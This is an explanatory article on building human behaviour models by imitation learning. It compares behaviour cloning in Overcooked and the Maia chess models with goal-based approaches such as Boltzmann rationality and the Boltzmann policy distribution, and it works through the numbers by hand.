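# Learning models of human behaviour by imitation: data costs, hand-designed features and transfer to new environments

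## What a human model is and how imitation learning builds one

A human model is a program that takes a description of a person's situation and gives the probability of each action the person might take next. For a driver approaching a junction, it might give a 70% probability of braking, 25% of holding speed and 5% of speeding up. Imitation learning is a common way to build such a model. Researchers record what many people do, then train a program, usually a neural network, to reproduce their actions.

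The simplest use of a human model is to predict what people will do. A robot working beside someone has to predict how that person's arms will move so it can avoid them, and a self-driving car has to guess whether another driver will give way. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, list driving, arm motion and pedestrian navigation among the areas where researchers have used imitation to model people.

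A human model can also stand in for a person while an AI system trains. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error towards a numerical reward, needs a lot of practice. Laidlaw and Dragan trained AI partners for a cooking game in 500 rounds of 100,000 timesteps each. The game runs at about 400 timesteps a minute, so a live partner would have had to play for nearly three months without a break. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, describe the usual solution. Researchers fit a human model to a limited set of recordings, treat its choices as part of the environment, and train the AI system to maximise its reward alongside the model. The trained system is a best response to the model, and it should also work with real people if the model is close enough to them. Researchers also use a separate human model, called a human proxy, in place of real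 people when they test the finished system.

A machine that assists someone often has to infer what that person wants from what they do. If a human model gives the probability of each action under each goal the person might have, Bayes' rule can turn an observed action into evidence about the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a Minecraft player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too tall, the player breaks one block, and the assistant infers the right height and breaks the other excess blocks.

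Inference of this kind depends heavily on the human model it uses. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any of the models in common use. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that small errors in a human model can make the inferred goal arbitrarily wrong if an adversary picks them. They also showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving human models is worthwhile when those assumptions hold.

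### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the research on human models for collaboration uses a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version, which puts two cooks on a grid. At every timestep, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. Interacting with an onion dispenser picks up an onion, and interacting with a pot drops it in. Three onions make a soup, which cooks for 20 timesteps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. The dispensers never run out, so the score depends on how many soups the pair can deliver in the time allowed, typically 400 timesteps.

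The rules are the same in every kitchen, but the floor plan changes, and with it the kind of coordination the cooks need. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts:

- Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook an edge at different jobs, so the pair does best by dividing the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel between opposite corners without blocking each other's way.
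- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is easy to miss, passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them round it.

Carroll and colleagues use an example from Asymmetric Advantages to show why an AI cook needs to predict its partner. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI cook faces a pot that still needs onions. Given the floor plan, it would be most efficient for the human to turn round and fill the pot while the AI cook delivers the soup. But the human is visibly going for a plate. An AI cook that expects an optimal partner still heads for its own dish dispenser, so both try to deliver the same soup. A better prediction can avoid this clash. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI cook that expects the human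 to deliver a finished soup prepares onions for the next one.

Both cooks can see everything in the game. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this as a reason for using it, since any difficulty in coordinating must then come from the partner's behaviour rather than from hidden information. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use the game to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Their own tests still include the five original layouts and a human proxy trained by imitation, alongside 73 real players. All this research relies on a game with six actions and one recipe, so its results may not hold in other settings, such as traffic.

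### States, actions and policies

Researchers describe human models using terms from sequential decision-making. The environment is the setting and its rules, such as the kitchen's floor plan and cooking times. A state, written s, is the full situation at one moment, including where the cooks stand, which way they face, what they are holding and what is in each pot. An action, written a, is one of the six moves. The environment's rules determine how likely each next state is, given the current state and the cooks' actions.

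A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each available action a in each state s. For example, if a cook holding an onion faces a pot that has room, a sensible policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to "interact" and split the remaining 0.1 among the other five actions. A human model is an estimate of the policy that a person follows.

Writing a person's behaviour as π(a | s) leaves out their goals and how they learn as they play. Laidlaw and colleagues include the goal by writing the human policy in their Minecraft game as depending on both the state and the goal. A model without the goal can still predict actions well, but nobody can use it to infer what the person wants from their actions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their human model does not learn during a game, although the real players in their study worked out their AI partners' odd habits and adjusted to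 them.

### Behaviour cloning, worked by hand

Imitation learning covers any method that trains a policy to reproduce recorded behaviour. The simplest such method, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning, like labelling photographs. The recorded state is the input, and the action the person took is the correct label. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, stresses that the method maps states directly to actions without modelling the reward the person was pursuing.

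Suppose the recordings contain N pairs of a state and the action that followed. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(π) = −(1/N) × [log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_N | s_N)]

The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes the objective this way. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially the same objective, but adds the person's task and the history of the situation to the state. The objective is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what the person did. This average is the cross-entropy, and lower is better.

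Take three recorded choices from a kitchen, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| What the person did | Probability the model gave it | Minus the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Moved left towards the onions | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Dropped an onion in the pot | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Stood still while the soup cooked | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The total is 3.219, and dividing by three gives a cross-entropy of 1.073. A model that gave each of the six actions a probability of 1/6 would score log 6, or 1.792, so this one has learned something. Most of its error comes from the moment when the person stood still. Raising the probability of that action from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the average to 0.842, whereas raising the probability of the onion drop from 0.8 to 0.9 would only reduce it to 1.034. The error grows as the model gives a lower probability to the action the person takes, and it is infinite if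 that probability is zero.

A well-trained clone that minimises cross-entropy reproduces the proportions in which people take each action, including their hesitations and mistakes. Suppose people who reach a certain state go left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. The model's cross-entropy in that state is lowest, at 0.611, when it assigns a probability of 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right. If it assigned 0.99 to left, its cross-entropy would rise to 1.389.

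Much of robotics uses imitation learning to teach a robot to do a task well, whereas human modelling uses it to predict what a person will do. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents behaviour cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally. A roboticist who wants a robot to pour tea would rather it didn't learn the demonstrator's spills, but a model meant to predict that person needs to include them.

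Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together and split each recording into two, one per cook. They turned each state into a list of numbers, called a featurisation, and fed it to a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which returned a probability for each of the six actions. They trained the network to lower the cross-entropy, making around 100 passes over the data. In early trials they also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the imitation from the real recordings, but plain cloning gave better human models, so they kept it.

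Neural networks of this sort are high-capacity models, which means they can fit almost any pattern of behaviour given enough data. Yang and colleagues point out that a network with random starting weights in effect has a prior, or starting assumption, that people act more or less at random. This prior is a poor description of someone cooking, so the network has to use some of the human recordings to learn basics such as putting onions in pots. A clone with low cross-entropy on the recordings may still fail to get through a whole game, because its own small errors can lead it into states that the recordings never covered.

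### Two families of human model

Laidlaw and Dragan sort human models for prediction and collaboration into two families. The first learns by imitation from large amounts of recorded behaviour, and the second assumes that people act nearly optimally for some reward, with random mistakes. The best-known example of the second is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better courses of action exponentially more often than worse ones.

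They object that imitation needs "a lengthy process of data collection, data cleaning, and feature engineering". Feature engineering means choosing by hand which numbers will describe a state. They add that a policy learned in one environment may not transfer to others, though they mention continuing work on that problem. They still call learned models very useful wherever someone can gather a lot of data in the environment where the model will operate. They also criticize a rival approach, Boltzmann rationality, which needs little data but misses systematic suboptimality, the departures from the best action that a person repeats consistently, such as always walking the long way round an obstacle.

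In the Overcooked studies, Carroll and colleagues recorded players separately in each of their five kitchens and trained a separate human model for each, using features they had designed by hand. By the time Laidlaw and Dragan reused those recordings, a small change to the game's rules had put them out of date. Soup had once started cooking by itself when the pot was full, but players now had to start it with an "interact" action. Laidlaw and Dragan had to insert this action into the recordings wherever the players would have needed it.

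Still, the complaint combines two criticisms that need separate evidence, since either could be true without the other. Data collection, cleaning and feature design cost money, and whether they cost too much depends on what the model is for. Poor transfer means that the model predicts badly in new environments, and spending more money in the original kitchen might not fix that.

Some methods do not fit neatly into this division. Laidlaw and Dragan mention methods that have no explicit human model and instead train an AI system with a wide variety of artificial partners, in the hope that real people's behaviour will fall within that range. Such a system may cooperate well, but it cannot predict a person's next action or infer their preferences. Other researchers combine the families. In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, the human models that worked best combined imitation with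 a search through possible moves.

Researchers disagree about how much a human model should rely on human data. Carroll and colleagues favour learning from data because they think even a crude model of real behaviour is a better guide to a partner than assuming the partner plays optimally. Researchers who use Boltzmann rationality would assume people's goals instead, so that they can predict behaviour in a kitchen where nobody has recorded a game. Yang and colleagues, and Laidlaw and Dragan using a different method, would replace much or all of the human data with behaviour computed from the rules and the reward. They would use observations of real people only to learn how those people depart from the computed behaviour.

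## The case for learning human behaviour from data

A model that computes people's actions from the rules and their goals also needs someone to describe how people fall short of the best action, and they do so for more reasons than anyone has managed to list. A flexible network trained by imitation doesn't need this list. It can learn to reproduce a mistake nobody has identified, provided the mistake appears regularly in the recordings and the network's inputs include whatever triggers it.

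Suppose two routes to the onions are equally short, and 80% of players take the left one out of habit. A model that assumes people choose routes by how good they are has to give each a probability of 0.5, so its cross-entropy stays at log 2, or 0.693, however many recordings it is trained on. A flexible model trained on enough players gives the left route a probability of 0.8, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.500.

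With only three recordings, the flexible model can do far worse. There is about an even chance (0.8³, or 0.512) that all three players went left. If they did, a clone that fits those recordings exactly gives the right-hand route a probability of zero, and its cross-entropy becomes infinite the first time someone takes it. So the argument is strongest where data are plentiful. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recordings of paired play for each Overcooked kitchen, while chess researchers can use hundreds of millions of games.

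### Cloned partners in Overcooked

By 2019, self-play and related methods had produced agents that did well against experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues suspected that such agents would do much worse as teammates, because a wrong expectation about the other player does more harm in a cooperative game. In their illustration, an agent in a competitive game plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent picks the branch worth 8 points and expects its partner to do the same, but the partner makes a mistake and the pair get 1.

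For each of the five kitchens, the researchers trained two clones on separate halves of the recordings, using 64 hand-designed features. One clone became a training partner for an AI cook, and the other became the human proxy. For the proxy, they deliberately chose a clone that scored slightly higher than the training partner.

They then compared three main kinds of AI cook, all trained by reinforcement learning. The first learned by self-play. The second learned by population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another and a mutated copy of the best regularly replaced the worst. The third trained with the clone. In most kitchens this third agent tended to leave the cooking to the clone, so in four of the five kitchens they trained it by self-play at first and gradually phased the clone in.

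The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even a plain clone playing as the AI cook. The agent trained with a clone beat both kinds of agent and came closer to the benchmark, which was the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

Carroll and colleagues also tested planning algorithms in two kitchens. A planner that computed the best joint plan for both cooks did badly with the proxy, partly because it assumed optimal movement and people move much more slowly. A planner with access to the proxy's exact policy did well. Although an approximate human model helped the reinforcement learner, a planner that used the other clone as its human model did much worse than the one with the exact policy, because the two cooks often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game.

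The user study had 60 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance found a significant overall difference between the agents (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). In some cases, a human paired with the clone-trained agent did significantly better than two humans together, which pure imitation of those humans would not normally achieve.

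These figures exclude 41 games. Some were broken or cut short, and in many others the participants mostly watched the AI or got in its way instead of really trying to cook. When Carroll and colleagues put these games back, the lead over the population agent held up, but the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The researchers decided to exclude the games after looking at the data, so the advantage over self-play is less secure than the main result suggests, although it's reasonable to drop people who aren't cooperating from a test of cooperation.

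### Why a crude clone helped

Self-play still relies on a model of the human, but a bad one, since the agent learns to work with a partner exactly like itself. Carroll and colleagues measured this by testing how well each agent predicted the participants' actions. Judged by cross-entropy, the clones did fairly well and the self-play and population agents did poorly.

The differences were visible in the games. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had only used the top pot. People used both, so the agent would wait for soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually relied on everyone going round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots in Asymmetric Advantages, and in Coordination Ring it often adapted to the person's route when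 carrying onions.

Another possible explanation is that the clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so practising with it exposes the AI cook to a wider variety of situations. Perhaps any erratic partner would have worked as well, even one that didn't act like a human. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also make an agent more robust, and it didn't help. But their population had only three agents, all with the same network design, so this is weak evidence about what a more varied set of partners could do.

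The clones sometimes got stuck repeating an action, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three timesteps in the same place. When paired with themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The researchers attribute the clone-trained agent's weaker results in those two kitchens to these poor clones.

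The clones' inability to adapt may explain why the advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept trying to take one path to the serving area even when someone was blocking it. Real players made up for some of the agent's faults by learning to keep out of its way, but the clones used in simulation could not.

### Maia and the prediction of chess moves

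Chess lets researchers test imitation with far more data at no extra cost, because people play online for their own enjoyment and the website Lichess publishes the games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had played over a billion games there and were adding more than a million a day. Lichess also gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average was 1525, and about 10% of players were above 2000.

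Chess programmers already had a simple theory that weak players play badly because they don't look far enough ahead. Chess sites use it to make beatable computer opponents, by limiting how many moves ahead the program searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether this makes a program play like a weak human, and found that it makes the program weaker but not more human. They used 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, each with a different search limit. The versions chose the same move as a person between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions predicted players best at almost every level.

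The Maia models use the network design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play, but train on human games. There are nine models, each trained on 12 million games from a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The network receives the current position and the previous 12 turns, and it learns to predict the next move by minimising cross-entropy. It doesn't search ahead. Adding a search, which makes AlphaZero much stronger, lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

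The researchers scored the models by move matching, the percentage of positions in which the move a model rated most likely was the one the person played. They left out the opening turns, which players often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. A player has over 30 legal moves on average, so random guessing would score very low.

The Maia model trained on the 1100 rating band predicted players' moves with up to 50.8% accuracy, and the model for the 1900 band reached 52.9%. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, reached at most 46%. Each Maia model was most accurate on players rated close to its own band and less accurate on players rated further above or below it. Even the worst mismatch, the 1900 model predicting 1100-rated players, scored 46%.

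Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's serious mistakes, which matters most for the argument about unlisted errors. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) examined human biases that other researchers had documented, such as following rules of thumb taught in chess clubs. Most of them seem to appear in Maia's moves, although nobody programmed them in. An exception was the reluctance to move pieces backwards, which Maia showed no more than Leela did.

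### Later chess models

Because the nine Maia models were trained separately, their predictions could be inconsistent across skill levels. One model might predict that players at its level would find the right move, the next that slightly better players would blunder, and a third that still better players would find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. In a random sample of positions, the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of cases with the original models, compared with 27% with Maia-2. Maia-2's average accuracy was 53.25%, against 51.39% for the best single Maia model.

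The next version, Maia-3, treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and uses a method of relating squares to one another that suits the way chess pieces move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from blitz games, which allow each player only a few minutes:

| Model | Parameters (adjustable weights) | Moves matched |
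|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, which reads the game as a list of moves | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

This comparison is a little unfair to Maia-2, because Tang and colleagues trained it on slower "rapid" games. *Matilda* (2026) also tests the models separately on rapid games, and Maia-3 still did better at every level. Its lead was 3.4 points for players rated 900 to 1200 and 9.2 points for those rated 2500 to 2800, where it matched 61.2% of moves.

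The larger lead among strong players fits Monroe and colleagues' account of where the remaining errors come from. Weaker players are inconsistent, and accuracy on their moves seems to level off at around 50% however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn, so a bigger network helps more. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) similarly notes that the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position. If the most popular move in a position accounts for 45% of players' choices, a model that sees only the position and ratings can match at most 45% of those choices. A score of 57% may therefore be much closer to the highest possible score than it looks.

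Much of the rise in accuracy from 51.6% to 57.1% came from better network designs and inputs rather than from more games. A version of Maia-2 trained on less data scored 52.74%, half a point below the full version. Tang and colleagues had also left earlier positions in the game out of the inputs, judging their effect "anecdotally small". When Monroe and colleagues tested this with their small model, including seven past positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and including 31 added nothing further.

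*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports a much bigger gain from context. Adding the last 20 moves and clock information raised accuracy on rapid games by 7.62 points, to 55.23%. The baseline was therefore about 47.6%, well below what Maia-2 achieved on its own test using only the position and ratings, so some of the gain probably reflects how weak that baseline was.

Clock information improves move prediction considerably when players are short of time. The Maia researchers had discarded moves made in time trouble as noise. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept them and gave the network each player's remaining time and recent pace. On games from May 2026, their model matched 57.88% of human moves under Maia-3's test conditions, compared with 57.46% for Maia-3. When they included every kind of position, the figures were 56.79% and 55.45%. When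 players had less than 5% of their time left, the new model led by 4.9 percentage points. The two models also differ in their training data, but scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those points.

Dziwniel and Lu also trained two smaller models that were almost identical, except that only one received the clock time as input. In severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first model a false reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions dropped to 9.0%. These results limit the claim that a flexible model needs no theory of human error. The network learned the effect of time pressure on people without anyone describing it, but only after someone had decided that the clock was worth including.

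Predicting a particular person's moves is harder than predicting those of players at a given rating. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) trained Maia-2 further on individual players' games, which raised average accuracy by only 0.5%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* found a similarly small gain from ordinary further training when a player had few recorded games. Its own method, which starts from the models of "prototype" players with many recorded games, gained 2.5 points.

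### What chess has that most settings lack

The rules and the board are the same in every game of chess, so a game played in 2023 is useful for predicting a different player's move in 2026. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, had to train new clones for every kitchen. The design of a network can also take advantage of the fixed board. Monroe and colleagues built theirs around the board's geometry, and they say that using the approach elsewhere would mean working out the right structure for each new problem.

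Chess records are also unusually complete. The position contains everything either player can see on the board, and Lichess automatically saves the moves, clock times and ratings, so Dziwniel and Lu already had the data they needed to study time pressure. A researcher recording drivers or cooks has to decide in advance what to measure, and can't find out later whether someone was in a hurry.

Maia also had many players to learn from. With 12 million games in each rating band, it could learn mistakes that any one person makes only occasionally. The 16 or so recordings for an Overcooked kitchen are too few to include many such mistakes. However, nearly all of the chess evidence comes from one website, and Dziwniel and Lu caution that people may play differently on other sites or on a physical board.

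## The case for assuming that people pursue goals

When someone designs a new Overcooked kitchen, there are no recordings of people playing in it, but the designer already knows a lot about what players will do. They want to deliver soup, soup needs onions, and the floor plan determines the shortest way from the onions to the pot. If the pot moves across the room, the cooks will go there too. A model trained to imitate players in the old kitchen may still predict that they will go to the pot's old spot, whereas a program that works out routes from the rules only needs the new floor plan.

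Researchers who favour this approach describe a person's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. In Overcooked the reward is known, but in other settings it may have a few unknown parameters, such as how much a commuter minds an extra minute on the road. Researchers can estimate these from a small amount of behaviour, even from a different environment. Citing research on driving, Laidlaw and Dragan say that these models tend to transfer more easily than imitation and cope better with distribution shift.

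The goal must be simple, though. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, notes that a suitable cost function can produce any pattern of behaviour. Someone who walks into walls all day could count as pursuing the goal of walking into walls. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that learning a reward function this flexible is equivalent to imitation learning and gives up the advantages of assuming a goal. A researcher who keeps the goal simple therefore needs another way to explain behaviour that doesn't serve it.

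### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality treats such behaviour as random error. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode, and let its return be the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for slightly less. The model gives each trajectory this probability:

p(τ) ∝ exp(β × return(τ))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities must still be scaled to add up to one. The number β controls how reliably the person picks good trajectories. If β is zero, every trajectory is equally likely, and when β is very large, the best one has nearly all the probability.

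Suppose a commuter can drive to work by route A in 25 minutes, route B in 20 or route C in 28. Let the return be minus the travel time in minutes, and set β to 0.175. If route B has a weight of 1, route A has a weight of exp(−0.875), or 0.417, and route C has a weight of exp(−1.4), or 0.247. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 0.25 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.15 for C.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives this formula from a few assumptions about choice. The main one is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. In the example, B is 2.40 times as likely as A, which is five minutes slower, and A is 1.69 times as likely as C, which is three minutes slower than A. B must then be 2.40 × 1.69, or about 4.06, times as likely as C, which is eight minutes slower than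 B. So when differences in value are added, the ratios must multiply. If better options must also be more likely, the exponential is the only function that meets this requirement.

The assumption fails when options are near-duplicates. Suppose the commuter's map shows two versions of route A that differ by a single street. Each gets the same weight as the original, so the predicted share of drivers going that way jumps from 25% to 40%, even though the roads haven't changed. Pitis suggests grouping similar options and then comparing the groups. He offers the derivation as guidance for designing artificial agents, so it doesn't show that people choose this way.

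Pitis also points out that a value of β is meaningful only for a given scale of rewards. If the commuter's return were measured in seconds instead of minutes, β would have to be 0.0029 to give the same predictions. A researcher who estimates β in one environment can reuse it in another only if the rewards are on the same scale.

### Four days on the slower route

Now suppose the commuter takes route A four days running. On day five, the Boltzmann model still gives route A a probability of 0.25. If its assumptions were right, four days on A would be a coincidence with a probability of 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, but the model cannot learn from it. Laidlaw and Dragan use a similar case to show what is wrong with Boltzmann rationality.

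The reason lies in the algebra. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probability of a trajectory breaks up into one factor for each step. These factors correspond to a single policy, called the maximum-entropy policy, combined with the environment's own rules. To predict the next action, we divide the probability of the history including that action by the probability of the history without it. Every factor from the past appears in both and cancels, which leaves:

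p(aₜ | everything so far) = π(aₜ | sₜ)

Once we know the current state, the person's earlier actions therefore make no difference to the prediction.

This result assumes that the goal is known. A modeller who was unsure of the goal might infer from four days on route A that the commuter likes the scenery. But if the modeller keeps adding terms to the reward, such as scenery, traffic lights and a favourite café, the reward function will again be able to fit any behaviour.

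Another solution is to assume that the commuter has a habit. Suppose there are three habits, one for each route, with prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. A person follows their habitual route on 90% of days and each of the other two on 5%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each habit by the probability of the observed choices given that habit. After four days on route A, habit A has a weight of 0.25 × 0.9⁴, or 0.164, while habit B has 0.60 × 0.05⁴, or less than 0.000004.

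| Days observed, all on route A | Probability of habit A | Probability of taking A the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 4 | over 0.999 | 0.90 |

If the commuter takes route A again on day five, the habit model's cross-entropy for that choice is 0.105, compared with 1.386 for the trajectory model. Both models have the travel times, and neither has recordings of other commuters.

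These numbers are invented, but habits like this are common. *Analysis of the Conflict between Car Commuter's Route Choice Habitual Behavior* summarises psychological research showing that people who often repeat a behaviour in a stable situation come to do it automatically, without deliberating.

### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution extends this idea from three habits to every possible policy. It assumes that a person settles on a policy, and that policies with higher returns are exponentially more likely:

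p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the average return that policy π would earn. After the person has taken actions a₁ to aₜ₋₁ in states s₁ to sₜ₋₁, Bayes' rule gives an updated distribution:

p(π | actions so far) ∝ exp(β J(π)) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)

To predict the next action, the model averages π(aₜ | sₜ) over all policies, weighting each by its updated probability. Policies that would have produced the person's past actions get more weight, so the model soon predicts mistakes that the person makes consistently.

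The formula also needs a base distribution, which is how common each policy is before accounting for the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan control it with a number α. When α is low, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state, and higher values make them more random. With six available actions and no information about the reward, seeing a person take an action once raises the probability that they will take it again in that state from 1/6 to 0.55 if α is 0.2, but only to 0.29 if α is 1. Laidlaw and Dragan mostly used 0.2, which predicted real players better than 1 did.

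In the base distribution, a policy's behaviour in one state is independent of its behaviour in any other. The reward links behaviour across states. If a cook carries onions to the left-hand pot, for example, only some ways of fetching a dish will still produce soup.

### Approximating the distribution

An Overcooked kitchen has too many possible policies to list, since each one specifies six probabilities in every possible state. Laidlaw and Dragan instead use neural networks to approximate the distribution over policies.

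The method starts with a network that takes two inputs, the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers called a latent vector, and returns a probability for each action. The latent vector stays the same throughout a game, so each vector defines a different policy. In a small test environment, a simulated person walks back and forth around an obstacle to collect apples from a tree. When the vector had only two numbers, one came to control which side of the obstacle the person took on the way to the tree, and the other controlled the side taken on the way back.

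The network then has to learn to produce policies in the right proportions. Minimising the difference between its output and the true distribution means maximising β times the average return plus the entropy of the policies, which measures how varied they are. Ordinary reinforcement learning can increase the first term, but the entropy of such a complicated distribution can't be computed directly.

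To estimate the entropy, Laidlaw and Dragan train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the first network's policies from policies drawn from the base distribution. It looks at ten states and the actions taken in them, and returns a score d(π). A perfectly trained discriminator gives each policy a score equal to the logarithm of how much more common it is in the first network's output than in the base distribution. A policy that is four times as common scores log 4, or 1.386. The first network then learns to maximise the average of:

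β J(π) − d(π)

If the generator produces the same few policies too often, their scores rise and its total falls, which pushes it to produce more varied policies. The two networks train in turns. This kind of training can be unstable, and giving the discriminator more than ten states made it less stable because the discriminator's task became too easy.

For the Bayesian update, Laidlaw and Dragan sample 50,000 policies, play out one game with each, and train a transformer, a network designed to process sequences, to predict the next action from the game so far. Predicting well requires inferring from the early moves what kind of policy is playing, so the transformer learns to approximate the update without computing it. They also tried estimating the latent vector directly, but this was slower and predicted real players less well.

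The last step trains a transformer to predict actions by supervised learning, as in behaviour cloning, but the data come from simulated players. When a real person plays, the transformer predicts their actions as if they were another sampled policy.

### Results in three kitchens

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing together in three kitchens, Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Each recording lasted about three minutes, and the models had to predict a player's next action from the game up to that point. A self-play agent and a Boltzmann-rational policy did no better than random guessing in any kitchen. The policy distribution, which was trained without human data, predicted almost as well as a clone trained on other people's games in the same kitchen.

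In the recordings from each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan found a player who returned to the same state several times and took the same suboptimal action each time. The policy distribution worked partly because it learned to predict these repeated actions, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting different ones.

However, most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing, so a model can get a good score by predicting "stay" with high probability. Laidlaw and Dragan demonstrated this with a version of the policy distribution that left out the reward and used random policies as the prior. This version seemed to rival both the clone and the original policy distribution, but it did badly once they removed the "stay" actions, which suggests that knowing the reward helps. Boltzmann rationality looked better with those actions removed, though still worse than the two leading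 models. The policy distribution had a cross-entropy similar to the clone's but was slightly less accurate.

The clone was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because its input was only the current state, while the transformer's input included everything the player had done so far. In their later Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues found that clones with memory predicted people better than clones without it, so a clone with memory might have beaten the policy distribution by more in Overcooked. But memory alone isn't enough, since an initially untrained network that Laidlaw and Dragan updated after each of the player's actions generally did worse than both the clone and the policy distribution.

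They also used the models as training partners for AI cooks, then tested each cook with a human proxy. Cooks trained with the policy distribution consistently did better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, and came close to those trained with a clone. The proxy was also a clone, which may have favoured the cooks that had trained with one. Giving the AI cook a memory of its partner's actions made little difference, which is surprising because the policy distribution should let a cook adapt to its partner. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that cooks with memory are harder to train.

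### When the assumptions fail

Overcooked suits this method unusually well because the reward is known and simulating millions of timesteps takes little compute. Even so, Laidlaw and Dragan gave the simulated cooks extra rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and phased these rewards out over 20 million timesteps. They also computed a new distribution for each kitchen. The method replaces recordings of people with computation, which requires a simulator that behaves like the real environment. For driving, that simulator would have to model the other human drivers.

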